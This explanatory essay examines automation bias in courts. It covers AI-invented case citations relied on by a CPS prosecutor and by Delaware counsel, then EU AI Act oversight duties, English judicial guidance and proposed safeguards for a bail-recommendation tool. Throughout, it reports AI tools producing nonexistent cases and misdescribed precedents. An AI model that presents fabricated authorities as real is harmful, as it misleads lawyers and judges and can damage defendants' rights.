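In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers that misusing AI could lead to penalties as serious as contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In February 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, admitted that one of its lawyers had cited non-existent decisions in an extradition case. Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a *Guardian* report, recounts both events.

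Two months after that admission, a senior CPS prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child for something he allegedly did at age 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers discovered the error only after the CPS gave them the record in October. The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real case. The High Court called her explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome.

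The CPS says it has strict rules on AI and that people must check the results. It is unclear whether this prosecutor had any training or had read the court's warning, so the case shows an error by an informed organisation, but not necessarily by an informed individual. The false citation reportedly came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. Someone who has learned to be careful with chatbots may not realise that AI answers in search results need the same care.

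*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which lawyers misdescribed cases even after a warning about their own brief. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' counsel admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. It no longer had the quotation marks, but it still described the cases wrongly.

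Counsel knew by then that the AI had made serious errors in this document, a far more specific warning than any course could give. The correction dealt with the visible sign of the problem, but apparently nobody checked the descriptions of the decisions against the decisions themselves. Counsel may have had too little time, with only one day, or may have been trying to limit the embarrassment. The case doesn't show how many other lawyers correct their filings properly after such a warning, because those corrections seldom make the news.

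### How legal work differs from medicine and flying

In both cases, the opposing side found the errors. Doctors and pilots lack this advantage, since nobody in a hospital has a professional interest in proving a diagnosis wrong. Opponents can also recover money for finding errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge awarded nearly $39,000 to lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations. An opponent may also be a better check than a co-pilot, who is on the same side and relies on the same aid.

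An opponent's check does not stop a lawyer from making the error, however, and she may be less careful if she expects someone else to find it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in these cases. The check also works poorly against omission errors, because an opponent has little reason to mention a useful argument that the lawyer's AI search missed. A person without a lawyer may be unable to check what the other side files.

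This check doesn't apply to judges' own use of AI until they issue a ruling. More than 60% of 112 federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work at least once (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes embarrassing mistakes that some judges have already made. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling, but only after deciding the case. This should protect his decision from the AI's influence better than it protects the text of the ruling.

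Slow or missing feedback probably makes the bias worse. A judge may hear about the next crime of a defendant she wrongly released, but she never learns that one she wrongly detained would have appeared in court and committed no offence. A system that recommends detention too often could mislead her for years without an obvious failure. Even though the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome, many still believed the AI's false labels.

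Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a right answer. In the JudgeGPT study, two experienced lawyers compared 90 pairs of judgments and agreed on which was better only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A lawyer who accepts weak advice can often find respectable arguments for it, so she may never discover that the AI misled her. But whether a cited case exists is a matter of fact, which may be one reason invented citations dominate the public record of legal AI errors.

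Having to give written reasons might make people look at the evidence, as accountability did for the non-pilots in Skitka's experiment. It didn't make the CPS prosecutor do so, and she included the invented case in her reasons three times. But her written reasons let the child's lawyers find the error, which they could not have found from her decision alone.

Appeal courts rarely reverse verdicts because of mistakes about evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite research on American federal courts in 1990, when they held about 20,000 trials a year. Appeal courts reversed only 30 verdicts for such errors. Most trials may have contained no serious error about evidence, but a judge misled by an AI should not count on an appeal court to notice.

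## What continued errors mean for legal decision aids

A judge's signature on an order normally settles who made the decision. When software has recommended the outcome, the signature is weaker evidence, because even warned and trained professionals follow some wrong advice. The case for building safeguards into the software and the procedure has four steps:

1. Professionals who know that an aid can be wrong still follow some of its wrong advice.
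2. A warning, a course or a signature therefore does not show that a judge decided independently.
3. A court that needs independent decisions must look for assurance elsewhere.
4. It should find that assurance in the design of the aid and the procedure for using it.

### How well the argument holds

The evidence that informed professionals still make commission errors comes mainly from pilots and doctors. Nobody has run a comparable test on judges, although their trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence suggests they would follow some wrong advice too. The argument holds whatever the exact rate, provided that judges sometimes sign a wrong recommendation without weighing the evidence and that a reader of the order cannot tell when this has happened.

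Suppose a bail tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Judges follow all the correct ones and 43 of the wrong ones, the same share that Skitka's students followed after bias training. Judges sign all 1,000 orders whether they relied on the tool or decided independently, so a signature shows who is responsible for an order but not how the judge reached it. Agreement with the tool doesn't prove that a judge relied on it either, because a judge who weighed everything herself would also agree with most correct recommendations.

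EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice similarly asked whether the score had in practice determined the lender's decision, even if an employee could formally decide otherwise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that an organisation could meet the newer rules on human oversight of AI and still be making decisions that data protection law counts as automated.

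A judge's imperfect check may still be better than none, depending on three numbers: the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of those that she corrects (c), and the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly reverses (f). Her check reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and she corrects 57% of its errors, she can wrongly reverse up to 6.3% of its correct recommendations before she adds more errors than she removes. If the tool is wrong in only 1% of cases and she corrects the same share, the limit is about 0.6%. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so courts can't assume that their judges would stay below the limit.

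A judge who is biased toward a tool's recommendations may still be worth keeping, for example because she considers facts that the tool leaves out. But that doesn't make her signature better evidence that a recommendation is right. Overestimating how many errors she catches is also dangerous, because a court that expects judges to catch 95 of 100 wrong recommendations may buy a less accurate tool than if it expected them to catch 57.

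An accurate aid can still improve decisions overall, as it did for Skitka's students, and this is a good reason not to ban such tools. But the argument is stronger for hospitals than for courts, because a hospital can often find out which diagnoses were right. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of a legal procedure can only be assessed by another legal procedure. A court can count how many released defendants reoffend, but it has no comparable measure of whether an AI improves its rulings. Even if rulings do improve on average, that doesn't help a defendant whom the court wrongly detained.

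The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the fact that training often fails doesn't show that design succeeds. The word "Verify" on the students' screens had no measurable effect, while bias training may have prevented about a third of their commission errors. Courts should therefore rely on training or design only as far as its measured effect justifies. Design has a practical advantage, since it operates in every case and a court can test two versions against each other.

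### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act names automation bias directly. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also enable the overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to trust the system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. These duties to overseers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

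The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but does not mention automation bias. As a deployer, a court would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

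The Act requires more than awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions for police and border work. Pairs of students in Skitka's experiment missed about as many events as students working alone, but they sat together and used the same aid. Separate checks might work better if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

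### Which court tools are high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* of the Act include AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. *Recital 61* justifies this by the risk of bias, errors and opacity, and by the possible effects on the right to a fair trial. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Law Enforcement* give examples of which uses count as high-risk and which don't.

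| What the tool does | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Selects precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Estimates for a criminal court whether someone will reoffend | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Searches a public database of decisions and summarises them | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a ruling that the judge wrote | Exempt |
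| Lists facts that the judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt if it does not suggest the answers |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |

A tool that recommends bail decisions from the risk of reoffending would therefore be high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude tools for lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The duty to enable awareness would then not cover the tools that gave lawyers invented citations. The guidelines are not binding.

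Some exempt tools could still cause automation bias. If a tool lists facts missing from a judge's draft, she may assume the list is complete and overlook a fact that the tool also missed. That would be an omission error, like those of the mammogram readers. Summaries of decisions carry a similar risk, since American public defenders found misleading summaries harder to notice than wrong citations. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and that no authority checks this before the product goes on sale. They suggest that a provider claiming an exemption should first have to consider the safeguards in Article 14.

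### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply normally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If a court counts as a public authority, it could install a drafting tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duty to enable awareness of automation bias applies.

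Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Providers still have no official standard for keeping overseers aware of automation bias.

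The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which already applies and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee any particular level. The lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

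Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations do not need certificates or standardised courses. But it warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm, and it recommends keeping records of any training. Such records would show that a court had trained its judges, but not whether the training had made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

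The change probably removes little proven protection, because no trial has shown that AI-literacy training reduces commission errors. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign trained overseers once Article 26 applies. Until then, a court could meet its duty under Article 4 with a general course that never mentions automation bias.

### Criticisms of the awareness rule

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for explicitly giving the duty to providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the court decides how many cases a judge hears, how long she has for each, what training she gets and what she is accountable for. A judge with 40 bail hearings in a three-hour morning has four and a half minutes for each, and a notice on the screen can't change that. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts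 and other deployers should share the duty where they control the causes. They base this on Article 26's requirement of competence, training and support, but courts may not accept that reading.

Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, or protect themselves by making overseers too suspicious of the system's advice. A provider that urges judges to doubt every recommendation can claim to have enabled awareness of automation bias, but defendants suffer when judges reject correct advice. The Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in its legislative history to explain why. They suggest that lawmakers may prefer human errors to errors that shift power to machines.

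Enforcement is also difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one decision rarely reveals a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias and check the logs for suspiciously quick decisions. Even then, people may disagree about the right outcome, and unless they agree that the tool was wrong, nobody can show that it was wrong to follow it. In one of their examples, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still consider the selection fair.

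It should be easier to prove that a decision aid caused an error when people seldom make that error unaided. In the simulated consultations, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases when they saw it and in 40.4% when they did not. If that difference is real and the display never steered anyone away from the error, the display caused only about 29% of the matching errors among doctors who saw it, too few to show that it probably caused any particular one. For medical students who withheld a safe medicine after a false alert, the same calculation gives 88%, because students without alerts seldom made that mistake. A bail decision is probably more like the diagnosis. A ruling that cites a nonexistent case is an extreme version of the false alert, since a judge would be very unlikely to invent the same case unaided.

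Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Such a clause would make it harder to defend giving only a warning, because many errors remain after warnings. But it could require little that is specific to judges until researchers test the remedies on them.

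### The case for the rule

The best defence of Article 14 is that it requires more than awareness. Its first paragraph requires systems that people can oversee effectively, with suitable interface tools. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that this makes effectiveness the legal test, so a notice that changes nobody's behaviour would not be enough. The requirement that people "remain" aware also supports a strict reading, because a lecture before the system's first use is unlikely to keep a judge aware of the bias two years later.

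Vague wording has advantages when the science is unsettled. If lawmakers had required a prompt to verify every output, providers would now have to build a feature that did not work in Skitka's experiment. Naming the bias also gives a defendant's lawyer a reason to ask what the provider did about it. Wilson and Brekke argued that people cannot correct a bias they don't know about. If they are right, awareness is a sensible minimum.

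This defence works only if regulators and courts insist on effective oversight. If they accept a paragraph in the user manual as enough, Article 14(4)(b) will in practice require only a warning that the system can be wrong, and the experiments give little reason to expect such a warning to help much.

### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales has focused on the person using the tool. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, first issued in December 2023 and revised in 2025, states that judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research that judges cannot verify independently, but accepts it for summaries and administrative tasks.

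Judges can follow this advice without waiting for technical standards, and it covers ordinary chatbots. Article 14 may not cover them, because Annex III depends on a system's intended use and the provider of a general chatbot may not have intended it for courts. But the advice relies partly on telling judges to check answers, and an instruction to verify had no clear effect by itself in Skitka's experiment. Limiting the tasks looks more promising, because it keeps judges away from answers they cannot easily check. The training for JudgeGPT seems to have had that effect in Pakistan, though nobody measured whether it reduced errors.

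English judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. But Article 26 would require a court to tell the people concerned that it was using a high-risk system, which would give their lawyers a chance to challenge the recommendation.

### Designing a bail tool

A legal decision aid might read a case file, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, recommend release or detention, and draft a short order with reasons. Several features could make its errors easier to catch, but none has been tested experimentally with judges.

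The court could keep the tool closed until the judge has read the file and recorded her own decision with one reason. Xu's study partly supports this, since physicians in it deferred less to an AI when they formed their own judgment first. A judge who reads the file first may also notice a fact that the tool left out, though this benefit is only inferred. With four and a half minutes per hearing, she might just enter a guess, so the court would also have to allow more time.

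The tool could display the source beside each factual claim in the draft. If the draft mentions two missed court dates, the judge would see both entries in the court record. This should make checking quicker, but that it would reduce errors is an inference. Physicians in Chanda's study were much worse at resisting wrong advice when they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer. The tool should therefore show the passage itself, not just a link. It could also prompt the judge to enter the dates of the missed hearings, since some students in Berlin opened the right data and failed to take it in. No passage can confirm the draft's prediction, because the file only covers past events.

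Showing how uncertain the tool is about each case has the best support from tests with users. Pilots and doctors both did better with this information, although the doctors also saw a figure for the tool's general accuracy. Applying this result to judges is an inference. Accurate uncertainty ratings would be harder to produce for bail decisions, and hardest to test where the tool recommends detention, because the court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. No later event would show whether the legal reasoning in the draft was correct.

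The tool could also present the best case against its own recommendation. Considering alternatives has reduced other biases in experiments, and Jovchevski and colleagues recommend showing contrary evidence, but any benefit to judges is an inference. A weak counterargument may make the recommendation look even stronger. It would be safer to give the prosecution and the defence the recommendation and the data behind it before the hearing, so that someone with a reason to find weaknesses can look for them. Opposing lawyers have caught invented citations, but no study has measured how often they would catch a misleading risk score.

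Planted errors would let judges experience the tool's failures safely. The Berlin experiments support this approach for students, but only for the kind of error they had met in training, so a court would need to plant several kinds. The draft might attribute another person's conviction to the defendant, omit a missed court date or cite a repealed law. These errors have known right answers, so the court wouldn't have to settle what a correct bail decision is. It should plant them in fictional or closed cases, because an error planted in a live case could put someone in jail. Whether judges would apply the lesson in real hearings is unknown.

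Finally, the court could measure how often judges abandon a correct first decision after a wrong recommendation. Researchers have used this method with doctors, so there is good evidence that it can detect automation bias. But there is no direct evidence that measuring these reversals reduces them. Holding people accountable reduced errors among students but not pilots. Judges might also learn to enter a first decision that they expect to match the tool's recommendation.

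Suppose 30 judges each reach the right decision in 20 test cases, then see a wrong recommendation in every case. If they switch to the wrong decision in 240 of the 600 cases, the court can estimate the switching rate at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 44%, or wider if some judges are much more susceptible than others. For a single judge who switched in eight of 20 cases, the interval runs from about 19% to 64%, which is too wide to justify ranking or disciplining anyone. The test should also include correct recommendations, to show whether judges reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm aversion). If the switching rate is too high, the court can turn off the recommendations and keep the part of the tool that finds documents in the file.
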